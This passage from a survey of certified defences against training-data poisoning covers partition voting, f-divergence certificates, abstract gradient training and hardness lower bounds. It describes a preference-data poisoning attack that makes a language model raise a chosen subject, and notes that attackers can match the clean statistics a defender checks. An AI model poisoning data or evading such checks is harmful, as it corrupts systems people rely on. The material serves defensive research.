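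Nine added images are far fewer than the hundreds used in many attacks on CIFAR-10. But Lukas and Kerschbaum's attack usually succeeded with only five, so the certificate covers some real attacks.

If the attacker can only flip labels, every network can safely use all the images without their labels. Levine and Feizi first train a shared set of features on the unlabelled images and then use each part's labels only for the final step. This keeps accuracy near 90 per cent even with 1,000 parts.

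*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes n clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If a task needs 1,000 examples, for instance, a data set of 50,000 could tolerate on the order of 50 poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, partitioning the training set into about N/n parts is optimal up to a constant factor, provided that the networks learn from as few examples as possible.

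### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Levine and Feizi assume that one bad example can always change a network's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses white-box information about the networks to calculate how robust the whole vote is to changed labels.

Partitioning is harder when the data are a graph, because splitting the connections removes information that the networks need. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), plain partitioning into more than about 30 parts made the vote less accurate than a network that ignores the connections. A modified method restored accuracy to 70–80 per cent in most cases. When the attacker could change both labels and connections, the data could be split into only about ten parts, and there was hardly any usable certificate against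 even one change.

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each network on a small random sample of the data and add random noise to the examples. If 2 per cent of the data are poisoned, a sample of 100 contains two poisoned examples on average, and the noise can hide small changes to them. Their certificate also covers a small trigger added to the test input, so a defender can certify a clean image against every trigger up to a given size.

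When 2 per cent of the training data was poisoned, this method correctly classified and certified more than 45 per cent of test images in telling handwritten 1s from 7s. An earlier method that adds noise without taking samples certified nothing useful beyond 0.5 per cent. But the attacker had to keep labels correct and could change each image by a distance of at most 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes an image by that much. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for the handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

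*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single network instead of using a vote. For each weight, the method calculates a range containing every value the weight could reach under any allowed change to the training data, and it updates these ranges at each training step. If every network within the ranges gives the same answer, the prediction is safe. The ranges may include networks that no attack could produce, so the method can fail to certify a robust prediction.

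Voting can also help against attacks far larger than a certificate covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested a 2024 attack that manipulates 10 per cent of the human preference data used to train a language model, with the aim of making the model bring up a chosen subject. With the small model OLMo-1B and low randomness in its output, a vote among 20 models reduced the attack's success rate from 35.7 to 1.5 per cent for one subject and from 24.3 to 1.6 per cent for another. The partition argument does not explain this result, because poison on this scale can reach all 20 parts of the data. An attack designed against the vote might do better.

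### The lower bounds as a warning

The lower bounds are evidence against any claim that a fast method achieves near-optimal accuracy on every data set, because such a method would also have to solve the hard cases. These cases are simpler than deep learning in important respects, since the learner competes with a single linear classifier and may know the input distribution exactly. A defender with a more complicated model and no clean reference data lacks these advantages.

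Real attackers can also use the strategy from the proofs, which is to make the statistics that the defender checks look clean. Qi and colleagues did something similar with network activations. A defender who checks a fixed list of statistics should therefore expect attackers to match their clean values.

### The lower bounds as largely beside the point

Worst-case hardness has been a poor guide to what deep networks can learn. Abbe and colleagues note that finding the best fit for a network with only two hidden units is NP-hard, even when such a network produced the labels, yet engineers train networks with billions of weights. In the hard cases for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, even the best halfspace is barely better than random guessing, whereas ordinary image classifiers label more than 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

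The case against applying the bounds is stronger for backdoors, because the bounds concern average error, which does not capture them. Training networks on separate parts of the data and taking a majority vote gives a guarantee for individual inputs in polynomial time, and no lower bound for robust learning rules this out. The method's main weakness on CIFAR-10 is that each network has too few examples to learn from, which more computing time alone may not fix.
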